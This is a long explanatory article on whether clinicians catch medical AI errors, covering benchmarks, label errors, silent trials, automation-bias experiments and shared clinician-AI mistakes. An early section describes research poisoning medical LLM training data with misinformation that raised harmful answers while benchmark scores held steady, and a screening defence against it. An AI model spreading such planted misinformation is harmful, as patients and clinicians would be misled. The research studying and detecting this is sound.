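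Group results are also only as accurate as the labels used to calculate them. If clinicians never tested 30% of the patients in group B who had the disease, a model could miss all of those patients and still score 100% sensitivity for group B.

### Exam scores for language models

Developers often test medical LLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, many similar to those in medical licensing exams. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, consider the scores a rough screening tool at most. Leading models now get close to full marks, and some of the questions may have been in their training text.

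A model can also keep its test score when flawed training data make it more dangerous. Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the text in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). Models trained on the altered text were more likely to give harmful answers. A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, gives the increase as 4.8%. Yet these models matched the clean models on the benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical LLMs, probably because few benchmark questions covered the subjects of the misinformation.

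These harmful answers came from the training data. But the misinformation was deliberate, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary mistakes in medical text have the same effect.

Alber and colleagues also built a check that screens a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught (R) with the share of flags that were right (P):

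F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

Precision works out to about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. The check also missed 8.1% of the harmful content. Comparing claims with a database would also be a poor way to catch an answer whose only fault is a missing warning.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found that benchmark scores were just as uninformative for a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, although the false facts they used were not clinical advice. They trained two copies of the model on matching texts, one of which named the wrong capitals for certain countries. On 14,042 general knowledge questions, the copy trained on the false capitals scored only 0.31 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. A similar comparison using false statements about the spleen gave a gap of 0.21 points.

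Direct questions about the altered facts were much better at exposing the problem. In a related experiment, eight models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. But after training on less false text, two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so direct questions could miss the problem too. In the smaller of the two, these apparently sound facts accounted for 26 of the 63 times that a correct choice in a guessing game changed to the false capital. Two copies trained on true text differed in this way only about 3 times. A medical LLM might answer an exam question about a drug correctly and still give bad advice that depends on the same fact.

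### Better labels for the test cases

A developer who can't afford to relabel a whole archive may still be able to relabel the much smaller test set. Several radiologists can read each film without seeing the old label or the model's answer, then settle their disagreements. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), radiologists reviewed the images from 1,000 chest X-ray studies. Labels that software had taken from the reports covered only 55.6% of the findings on the images. In 194 studies, the label from the report was "abnormal" but the reviewing radiologists found no abnormality.

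The errors that remain are the ones both the old and new readers make. If a collapse is too faint for most radiologists to see, a panel will probably agree on "normal". Agreement is even weaker evidence of accuracy when the labels aren't independent. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) used two automatic labellers to score a tool that checks reports, and it warns that their agreement doesn't establish the clinical truth, since one was instructed to follow the other's conventions.

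Biopsies, further scans and follow-up can give an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the original image. A CT scan, for example, might show a collapse that the whole panel missed on the X-ray. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests laboratory tests, patient outcomes and agreement among experts as reference standards. But *The problem with the ‘truth’* cautions that even surgical and tissue findings can be incomplete or wrong in endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside it.

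Doctors rarely biopsy people who seem healthy, so a test set limited to patients with biopsy results leaves out many people whose disease clinicians overlooked. These same people are missing from the training labels. Following everyone up would find some of them, but a small lung collapse that heals without treatment may not appear in later records.

### Patients from other hospitals

Testing at another hospital can show that a model depends on local habits or equipment. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven types of model on each of four public X-ray collections and tested them on the other three, where performance fell substantially. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* cites a model whose AUC was 0.87 on images from the collection used to train it and 0.74 on images from another.

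A drop like this doesn't prove that the training labels were wrong, since two hospitals may define a finding differently. A model can also score well despite wrong training labels. Two of the four collections, from hospitals in Boston and Stanford, got their labels from the same software, so a model that learned the software's mistakes on the Boston films could score well on the Stanford films by repeating them. If radiologists at both hospitals customarily omit a finding, the test wouldn't detect that omission in the model either.

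### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on new patients and records its outputs without showing them to the treating clinicians. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 on held-back cases to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. It flagged all 523 kidneys, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

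The main cause was that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the team converted the new images, the AUC on the same kidneys rose to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The original test could not have revealed this problem, because its images had the same format as the training images.

Wrong labels could still have gone undetected in both trials. The team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. If surgeons had operated on some children who didn't need surgery, the model could have learned to recommend it for similar children, and the team would have scored those recommendations as correct in the silent trials.

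Silent trials also can't measure whether clinicians would notice a wrong output, because no clinician sees one. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that measuring how a model changes clinicians' behaviour or patients' outcomes takes an interventional study, in which clinicians do see the output. Such studies are rare. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the devices cleared in the US by 5 December 2025. Most flaws that a developer's tests miss will therefore reach clinicians before any such trial has measured how often clinicians catch them.

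## How often do clinicians reject wrong recommendations in experiments?

In one experiment, doctors stopped more than four-fifths of the dangerous recommendations they saw. In others, clinicians got most cases wrong when the AI was wrong. In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the AI's errors.

### Extreme doses in intensive care

The highest rejection rate comes from a simulated intensive care unit. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 intensive care doctors to treat six patients with sepsis, one after another. Each patient was a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the bedside nurse. The doctor assessed the patient, chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), and then saw the AI's doses on a screen. The doctor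 could revise the prescription, and had to say whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers wrote all the recommendations without using a real AI, so the errors did not come from training data. Of the 228 recommendations, 152 were safe and 76 were unsafe. An unsafe recommendation was an extreme underdose or overdose of one or both drugs. For example, one was to dramatically increase vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

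The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, so they missed 17%. Festor and colleagues also give a figure of 92%, which includes doctors who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion. The higher figure assumes that the senior doctor would have stopped the dose. It also counts some requests that had little to do with the AI, since the doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one. The choice of figure matters under the INERIS rule for industrial barriers, where a barrier that fails 17% of the time gets no credit but one that fails 8% of the time is treated as dividing the risk by ten.

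The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Suppose a hospital's system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them unsafe, and its doctors behave like those in the simulation:

unsafe recommendations that pass = 50 × 0.17 = 8.5

safe recommendations stopped = 950 × 0.29 = 275.5

So 8 or 9 unsafe doses get through, and the doctors stop about 276 safe ones, or between six and seven for every unsafe dose they stop. The ratio was much better in the simulation, where doctors stopped about 44 safe doses for every 63 unsafe ones, because a third of the recommendations there were unsafe.

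Stopping a safe dose may do little harm in this setting. Nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient with sepsis, and the doctors' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely, so a doctor who stopped a safe dose may just have preferred another reasonable one. But such a system is meant to improve on what doctors already do, and if its doses were better, rejecting 29% of them would lose much of the benefit.

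The 83% is probably higher than a hospital should expect. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses could overstate how often doctors would stop an unsafe one. The doctors were also under no time pressure, had chosen their own doses before they saw the AI's, and knew that nobody had yet evaluated the system on new patients. The researchers asked them each time whether they would stop the recommendation, a prompt they would not get on a busy ward.

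Eye-tracking worked for 19 of the 38 doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but not more at the chart or the monitor. This suggests that they caught the errors by recognising the doses as wrong on sight. They might well have missed an error that only a second look at the patient's data could reveal.

### A model trained to be biased

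*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing an error that a model had learned, and its clinicians coped much less well. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, they reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) was to be a cause.

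The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university, that the team deliberately trained models to be biased. For example, one model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over.

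These errors therefore came from the model's training, but not from ordinary mistakes in hospital records. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, says in the same article that a similar error could arise naturally if clinicians had underdiagnosed heart failure in women, because a model trained on those diagnoses could learn to underestimate women's risk.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the X-ray marking the areas that had influenced the prediction. For a biased model, the heatmap might highlight low bone density, a sign of age, instead of anything in the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians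 to notice that something was wrong. With heatmaps, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the small difference between clinicians who saw heatmaps and those who didn't could easily be due to chance.

The 11.3-point fall in accuracy is an average over all three diagnoses for every patient, so it does not measure how often clinicians missed the model's errors, and it may understate the effect of those errors. If the biased model was wrong about only one of the three diagnoses, and the clinicians' other two judgements did not change, their accuracy on the one it got wrong would have fallen by about 34 points.

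The Hospitalist reports that most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, so the added errors were mainly diagnoses of diseases that the patients did not have. The trial is less informative about errors like the missed collapsed lung, where the model misses a condition that the patient has.

### Wrong readings of mammograms

An early experiment on breast screening found an even larger effect. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings that guides follow-up. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made twelve of the next forty wrong.

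Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

Radiologists in the three groups failed to reject wrong suggestions at most 80%, 75% and 55% of the time. These are upper limits because a radiologist who rejected the suggestion but chose a different wrong category also counted as wrong. The comparison also used different films, so the twelve with wrong suggestions may have been harder to begin with. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a reason to investigate further, not as a demonstration of harm.

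Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made a better comparison by having ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme read the same 60 cases twice, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of these cases. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI.

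This is much like the case of the man with the collapsed lung. The readers were free to report cancers that the software had not marked, and they had found most of these cancers when working without it. The software made these errors itself, but the researchers did not trace them to its training data. It may have missed the cancers because of wrong labels in that data, because the cancers were faint, or for some other reason.

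False alarms had the opposite effect. In 14 cancer-free cases where the AI had marked suspicious areas, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, possibly because the AI gave each area a score from 0 to 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked as suspicious without AI and only two with it. The AI's marks on that mammogram had scores of 10 and 35, which may have reassured the readers.

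The study was a small pilot, and the AI was wrong in almost half of the cases, far more than in ordinary screening. Every reader used the AI in the second round, so the order of the rounds could have influenced the results. But order alone seems unlikely to make readers worse at detecting cancers and better at recognizing normal films.

### Wrong risk estimates

A recommendation can also mislead clinicians about what to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast imaging cases without images. An LLM wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked them and set the correct answers. Each case came with a cancer risk estimate and a sentence interpreting it. About half of the estimates each resident saw were wrong, usually by around 40 percentage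 points, and these errors were also planted.

The residents chose a BI-RADS category and then recommended a biopsy, more imaging, early follow-up or routine screening. These management recommendations were right 84.0% of the time when the estimates were correct, but only 67.3% of the time when the estimates were wrong. Accuracy on the BI-RADS category also fell, from 72.7% to 62.0%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Almost all of the drop in management accuracy was among residents in their first three years, who fell from 77.3% to 45.3%.

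Dusunceli Atman and colleagues interpret this to mean that trainees may identify a lesion correctly and still let the AI sway their decision about the patient. A hospital that checked only whether doctors had classified the scan correctly would miss this error. But the researchers scored the two answers separately and did not count how many residents got the category right and the management wrong. The totals are enough to show that this happened in the uncertain cases, but not in the others. When the AI's estimates were wrong in the uncertain cases, early residents got 52% of categories right but only 40% of management decisions, so at least 12% of responses (3 out of 25) must have combined a correct category with a wrong decision.

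A much larger study used a risk score for patients who might be deteriorating. It had 462 participants, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten patients' vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

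Accurate predictions improved the participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, which is possible when performance is measured as the gap between two ratings rather than as a share of correct answers. Suppose participants working alone rate their concern at 7 for emergency patients and 4 for stable patients, a gap of 3. If a misleading prediction changes the ratings to 4 and 5, the gap becomes −1, and the participants are more concerned about the stable patients. Highlighting data that contradicted the prediction made very little difference.

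The study measured changes in participants' concern and gave them no recommendation to accept or reject, so it does not provide a miss rate. Nearly all the participants were students, so the results are also a poor guide to how experienced nurses would respond. The published account does not connect the misleading predictions to faults in training data.

### Wrong advice from language models

An LLM can explain its answer, which gives a doctor more to check but can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half got error-free advice. For the other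 half, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the six cases.

Other doctors, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the quality of the participants' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

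The effect on doctors who read a flawed answer was probably larger. If all of the loss came from the three flawed cases, doctors lost 28 points on those cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points. This estimate is rough because the doctors who chose to consult ChatGPT may have differed from those who did not.

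However, the trial did not compare flawed advice with no advice. The first group had correct advice on all six cases, which may have helped those doctors score higher than they would have alone. Part of the gap between the groups could therefore come from the first group's extra correct advice, and the rest from harm caused by the errors.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that false information from any source harms reasoning, so the trial does not necessarily show that doctors respond to AI in a special way. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* offers some support for this objection. It describes research in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones, perhaps because a suggestion makes people favour evidence that confirms it. This explanation would apply equally to a suggestion from a colleague.

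However, Festor and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI advice influenced people's final decisions significantly more than human advice did. In their own simulation, a nurse had three scripted attempts to change each doctor's mind about one of the two unsafe recommendations the doctor received. Only two of the 38 doctors switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. But this isn't a fair comparison with the AI, because the nurse spoke after the doctors had committed themselves, which makes any advice easier to resist.

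The trial by Qazi and colleagues can't establish that the doctors trusted the false statements because they came from an AI. It had no third group that received the same statements attributed to a colleague or a textbook. A wrong diagnosis does the same harm whatever persuaded the doctor, but the reason affects the choice of remedy. If the problem is false information in general, warnings about AI would be less likely to work. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests such warnings on 72 doctors.

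Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used an LLM's own mistakes instead of planted ones. They did not trace the mistakes to training data, and some may have come from the system's search of guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave an answer, saw the LLM's answer with its sources, and then kept or changed their own.

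With the LLM's help, overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions, as clinicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without the LLM, so some of the corrections might have happened anyway.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (64.6%) and gave it up in 17. With so few decisions, the estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a true rate from 51% to 78%. Physicians were much less likely to keep their answer when they thought the LLM's sources supported its answer. In total, physicians changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones, but wrong advice doesn't explain the other 6 changes, because the LLM had agreed with the physician's original answer.

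The physicians also rejected correct advice. In the 171 decisions where they were wrong at first and the LLM was right, they failed to reach the correct answer in 61, or 36%. Sánchez describes a more extreme result from a trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors who often reject wrong recommendations may also often reject correct ones, so a low miss rate alone does not show that a review process works well.

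### Why the rates differ

Five of these experiments allow at least a rough estimate of how often wrong advice ended in a wrong result. The estimates range from 17% to about 80%.

| Experiment | Source of the wrong advice | Share of advice that was wrong | Result when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Planted | 33% | Doctors did not stop 17% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Planted | About 50% | 33% of management decisions wrong |
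| Taib and colleagues | Commercial model's own errors, cause unknown | 47% | Readers missed 61% of the cancers that the AI missed |
| Chanda and colleagues | LLM system's own errors, cause unknown | 12.5% | 66% of final answers wrong |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Planted | 30% | 55% to 80% of categories wrong |

The results differ partly because some errors were more obvious than others. An intensive care doctor who has just chosen a dose will probably notice if the AI proposes an extreme one. A slightly wrong BI-RADS category, or a faint cancer that the AI leaves unmarked, is much harder for a radiologist to notice.

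However, a bigger error isn't always easier to reject. The nursing participants did worst when the prediction was most wrong. Most of them were students, and an extreme prediction can pull a person's judgement further from the truth if they have no firm opinion of their own. The doctors in the sepsis simulation could compare the AI's doses with their years of practice and with the doses they had just written down.

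Error rates also differed between the experiments, and most were far higher than a hospital would tolerate. A reviewer who sees an error every second or third case may become suspicious and check more carefully. If so, miss rates would be higher in practice, where a reviewer may see dozens of correct results between errors. But participants can adjust to an error rate only if they notice the errors, and Chanda and colleagues never told their participants which answers were wrong. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* reports that the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions did not change how readily they accepted later ones.

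Even if miss rates stayed the same, a smaller share of rejections would be justified if errors were rarer. In the sepsis simulation, about 59% of the recommendations that doctors stopped were unsafe. If only 5% of all recommendations were unsafe, as in the example of 1,000, 13% of those stopped would be unsafe. Doctors who discovered that most of their rejections were unnecessary might reject fewer recommendations, which would raise the miss rate.

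The choice of what to count can make an even larger difference. The dermatology results can produce three quite different figures:

- The physicians gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%.
- They gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they had been right and the LLM wrong, or 35%.
- They ended with a wrong answer in 61 of the 92 decisions where the LLM was wrong, or 66%.

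The last figure is the highest because it includes 44 decisions where the physician's initial answer and the LLM's were both wrong. None of those ended in a correct answer. This figure is the closest of the three to the miss rate a hospital would see, although some physicians may have ended with a wrong answer other than the LLM's. The 35% measures how well physicians stuck to answers they already had right, and the 2.3% depends heavily on how often the LLM was wrong.

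The most reassuring result in this literature comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%, and a pathologist replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's error in only 0.2% of observations. The errors were the model's own, with no known link to its training data.

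The 0.2% is a share of all observations, most of which contained no AI error to catch, so it doesn't measure how often pathologists missed an error. If the AI had been wrong in 2% of observations, the spoiled diagnoses would amount to a tenth of its errors, or a fiftieth if it had been wrong in 10%. The figure also excludes cases that the pathologist would have got wrong without AI. The comparable figure for the dermatology trial is 2.3%, so the lung pathologists lost correct diagnoses far less often, either because their AI was rarely wrong when they were right or because they were better at rejecting its errors.

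When the AI missed a cancer, the mammography readers missed it 61% of the time, but they had missed 29% of the same cancers on their own. The difference of 32 percentage points can be attributed to the AI, and it is the relevant figure for a developer who wants to know how much harm the software does. A hospital that relies on readers to catch the AI's errors should care about the full 61%, because all of those misses would reach the patient.

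### What planted errors cannot show

Planting errors lets researchers give every participant the same error and compare right and wrong advice on the same case. But errors that a model has learned from flawed records differ from planted ones in several ways that could change how often clinicians miss them.

First, learned errors tend to be concentrated in cases that are easy to get wrong, such as small lung collapses that look much like normal lungs. Researchers can plant an error in any case, including one where most clinicians already know the answer, which would make it easier to catch. But they can also write errors that are subtler than most of a model's real ones, so experiments could either overestimate or underestimate how often clinicians reject learned errors.

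Planted errors can also contain clues that real errors would not. If researchers change the diagnosis in an LLM's answer but leave some of the original reasoning, the two may not match, and a careful reader could notice. A model that has learned something false may give reasons that match its conclusion.

Clinicians also see the same error far less often in these experiments than they would in practice. A model that classifies small collapses as normal does so every time, for months or years. The doctors in the sepsis simulation saw two unsafe recommendations each, and the clinicians who used the biased model saw three sets of its predictions. Someone who met the same fault every week might eventually recognise it, or might come to regard "normal" as the usual reading for such films. Experiments that last an hour or two can't show which would happen.

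Researchers know the correct answer when they plant an error themselves, but if a model learned an error from flawed training data, the reference standard may contain the same error, as it can in a developer's own tests. Researchers would then count a doctor who correctly overrode the model as wrong, and could conclude that human review made the results worse.

A more direct experiment would train two models on the same films, one with the original labels and one with corrected labels. Errors that only the first model made would very likely be due to its labels, and clinicians could review them alongside planted errors on similar cases. A separate group would read all the films without AI, to show which errors clinicians could have caught. Jabbour and colleagues did part of this by training a biased model, but they chose the bias themselves, and none of the other experiments tested clinicians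 on errors known to come from flawed training data.

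## What happens when the clinician and the AI make the same mistakes?

A clinician's review helps only where the clinician and the model make different mistakes. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and so does a clinician working alone. If they get different cases wrong, the clinician could in principle stop all 100 of the model's errors. If they get the same cases wrong, the clinician has little chance of stopping any, as the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues showed. The model and the clinician are each 90% accurate either way, so a hospital can't tell from accuracy figures whether their errors overlap.

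### The arithmetic of shared errors

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives an invented example in which a clinician and an LLM each diagnose 1,000 cases without seeing the other's answer. The clinician alone is wrong in 8.0% of cases, the model alone in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
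| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

If the two sets of errors were unrelated, they would coincide at a rate of

0.095 × 0.075 = 0.0071,

or about 7 cases in 1,000. The example has 15, which is 2.1 times as many.

A reviewer's job is to catch the 75 cases where the model is wrong. Working alone, the clinician gets 15 of those cases (20%) wrong, compared with 9.5% of all cases. A hospital that used the 9.5% to predict its miss rate would expect about 7 errors to get through, but 15 would. The figure of 15 assumes that seeing the model's answer never sways the clinician, and automation bias would raise it.

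In this example, the correlation between the two sets of errors is only about 0.10, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Even a correlation this weak is enough to double the number of errors that get past the reviewer.

### Why the same cases defeat both

One possible reason the clinician and the AI make the same mistakes is that the model learned from clinicians. They wrote the reports that supply the labels, as well as the textbooks and case reports that LLMs train on. Amoei and colleagues warn that an LLM may learn from this text the same mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians.

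A model can make an error more consistently than the people it learned from. If radiologists leave 60% of small lung collapses out of their reports, a model trained on those reports can label all small collapses "normal". An emergency doctor who also overlooks 60% of small collapses would still catch 40% of the model's errors on these films. But if that doctor overlooks only 5% of large collapses, testing the system mainly on large ones would make the doctor's review look like a far better safeguard than it is for small ones.

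The other reason is that some cases are hard for everyone. A poor-quality image can lead a doctor and a model to make the same error for different reasons. Hard cases alone could produce the numbers in the example, even if the model had not copied anyone's mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases are hard, and the clinician gets 40 of them wrong and the model 30. If their errors are independent, both would be wrong in 40% × 30% of the hard cases, or 12. In the other 900 cases, the clinician gets 55 wrong and the model 45, and independent errors would overlap in about 3. In total, the clinician makes 95 errors and the model 75, of which about 15 are shared.

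So we can't tell from a high overlap in errors whether the training data caused it. The cause matters because correcting the labels would help if the AI had copied a habit from clinicians, but would do little if nobody could see the collapse on the film.

*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where hard images are the more likely explanation for shared mistakes. Experts reviewed the earlier mammograms of 729 patients with breast cancer. In about a quarter of cases, they judged that the cancer had been visible but two radiologists had missed it. Two AI models detected 83.0% and 79.8% of these missed cancers, compared with 89.5% and 87.3% of the cancers that the radiologists had caught. Both models therefore missed cancers about 1.6 times as often when the radiologists had missed them too. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers used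 in training, so the models had not simply learned to repeat the radiologists' "normal" for these patients. The models could still help, since they found around four-fifths of the cancers that both radiologists had missed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers met the same problem in software decades ago. Some safety-critical systems run several programs, written separately from one specification, and use the majority answer. Reliability calculations for such systems assume that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had students at two American universities write 27 programs to decide whether radar signals called for launching an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work. Knight and Leveson then ran every program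 on the same million test cases.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, given their individual failure rates. Two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the student programmers independently made the same mistake. Their programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs.

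The programs were short and mostly written by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other software. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it.

One explanation that Knight and Leveson considered is that testing may remove the faults peculiar to one program and leave the ones that several people would make. Testing a clinical AI model against clinicians' labels could likewise make it more accurate but leave the errors that its reviewers are least likely to catch.

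### How much do real errors overlap?

Figures from a Stockholm hospital are unusually clear because its radiologists had read the scans without AI. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three products on 3,902 emergency head scans, of which 176 showed bleeding in or around the brain. The first radiologist to read each scan, usually a trainee, had missed 24 of the 176. The best product, Aidoc's, missed 17. If their errors were unrelated, both would have missed the bleeding in about two or three patients, but both missed it in 7. The radiologists missed 41% of the bleeds that the AI missed, compared with 14% of all bleeds.

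Radiologists had annotated the scans used to train all three products, so the products may have learned the radiologists' habits, but Järlevi and colleagues did not trace the misses to the training data. Faint bleeds would explain the misses equally well. The numbers are also small, so a few cases either way would change the 41% considerably.

The true overlap could be larger. The researchers counted 3,517 scans as negative without looking at them again because both radiologists and all three products had rated them negative. If all five missed a bleed, the study would have recorded five correct answers.

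The AI can still be useful as a second reader. It found 17 of the 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, or 71%, compared with 90% of bleeds overall. If a radiologist had accepted every correct flag and dismissed every false one, the share of bleeds found would have risen from 86% to 96%. If the AI's errors had been unrelated to the first radiologist's, it would have risen to almost 99%.

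The main evidence that clinicians and AI fail differently comes from written cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared 40,762 sets of diagnoses by physicians with the answers of five LLMs on 2,133 cases. The LLMs agreed with one another more than with the physicians, especially when both answers being compared were wrong. When an LLM left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time and a group of five physicians 55% to 65% of the time, depending on the LLM.

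These results are good evidence that a physician is a better check on an LLM than a second LLM would be, but they don't show that physicians' errors are independent of an LLM's. Physicians listed the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases that an LLM missed, so they were wrong in 62% to 70% of those cases, compared with 49% of all cases.

| Comparison | Clinician wrong, all cases | Clinician wrong when the AI is wrong | Correlation of errors |
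|---|---|---|---|
| Amoei and colleagues (invented) | 9.5% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Järlevi and colleagues, Aidoc's product | 14% | 41% | 0.26 |
| Järlevi and colleagues, an unnamed product | 14% | 33% | 0.42 |
| Zöller and colleagues, five LLMs | 49% | 62–70% | About 0.3 |

The rows for the Stockholm hospital cover only patients who had a bleed. The correlation in every real comparison is well above the one in the invented example. The gap between 49% and 62–70% looks modest only because physicians got so many of these cases wrong. The cases came from a teaching platform whose editors may have favoured instructive ones, and the LLMs date from 2023 and 2024, so neither error rate should be taken as current.

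Zöller and colleagues also found that when a physician and an LLM were both wrong, they tended to choose different wrong diagnoses. If a patient has a clot in the lung and one diagnoses pneumonia while the other diagnoses heart failure, the disagreement gives the clinician a reason to doubt both, but nothing prompts anyone to look again if both diagnose pneumonia. Shared errors are most dangerous when the wrong answer is the same, and a model that learned its answer from clinicians' labels is likely to give the same wrong answer as the clinician.

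A comparison using newer models found heavy overlap in errors on a few cases. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested five AI systems and eight physicians on 150 invented consultations in Polish. All five systems chose the wrong main diagnosis in 8 cases. If their errors had been unrelated, that would probably not have happened even once. In 7 of the 8, every physician who saw the case was also wrong, although physicians were wrong only 43% of the time overall.

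Those seven cases may have been hard, or the reference standard may have been wrong. A reference standard is worth rechecking when no doctor's or model's answer matches it. The company that makes one of the five systems ran the study, though it had no obvious interest in this particular result.

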